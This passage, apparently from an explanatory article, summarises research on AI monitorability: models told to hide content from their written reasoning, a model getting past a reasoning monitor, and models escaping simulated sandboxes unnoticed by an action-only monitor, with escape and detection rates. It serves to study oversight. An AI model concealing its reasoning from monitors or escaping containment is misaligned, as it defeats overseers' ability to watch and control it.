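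AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar limit in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model. When Argon has a motive to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. So written reasoning is probably better evidence about long, difficult work than about a quick decision.

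An observer who stopped reading an agent's reasoning and watched only its actions could also miss a great deal. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.
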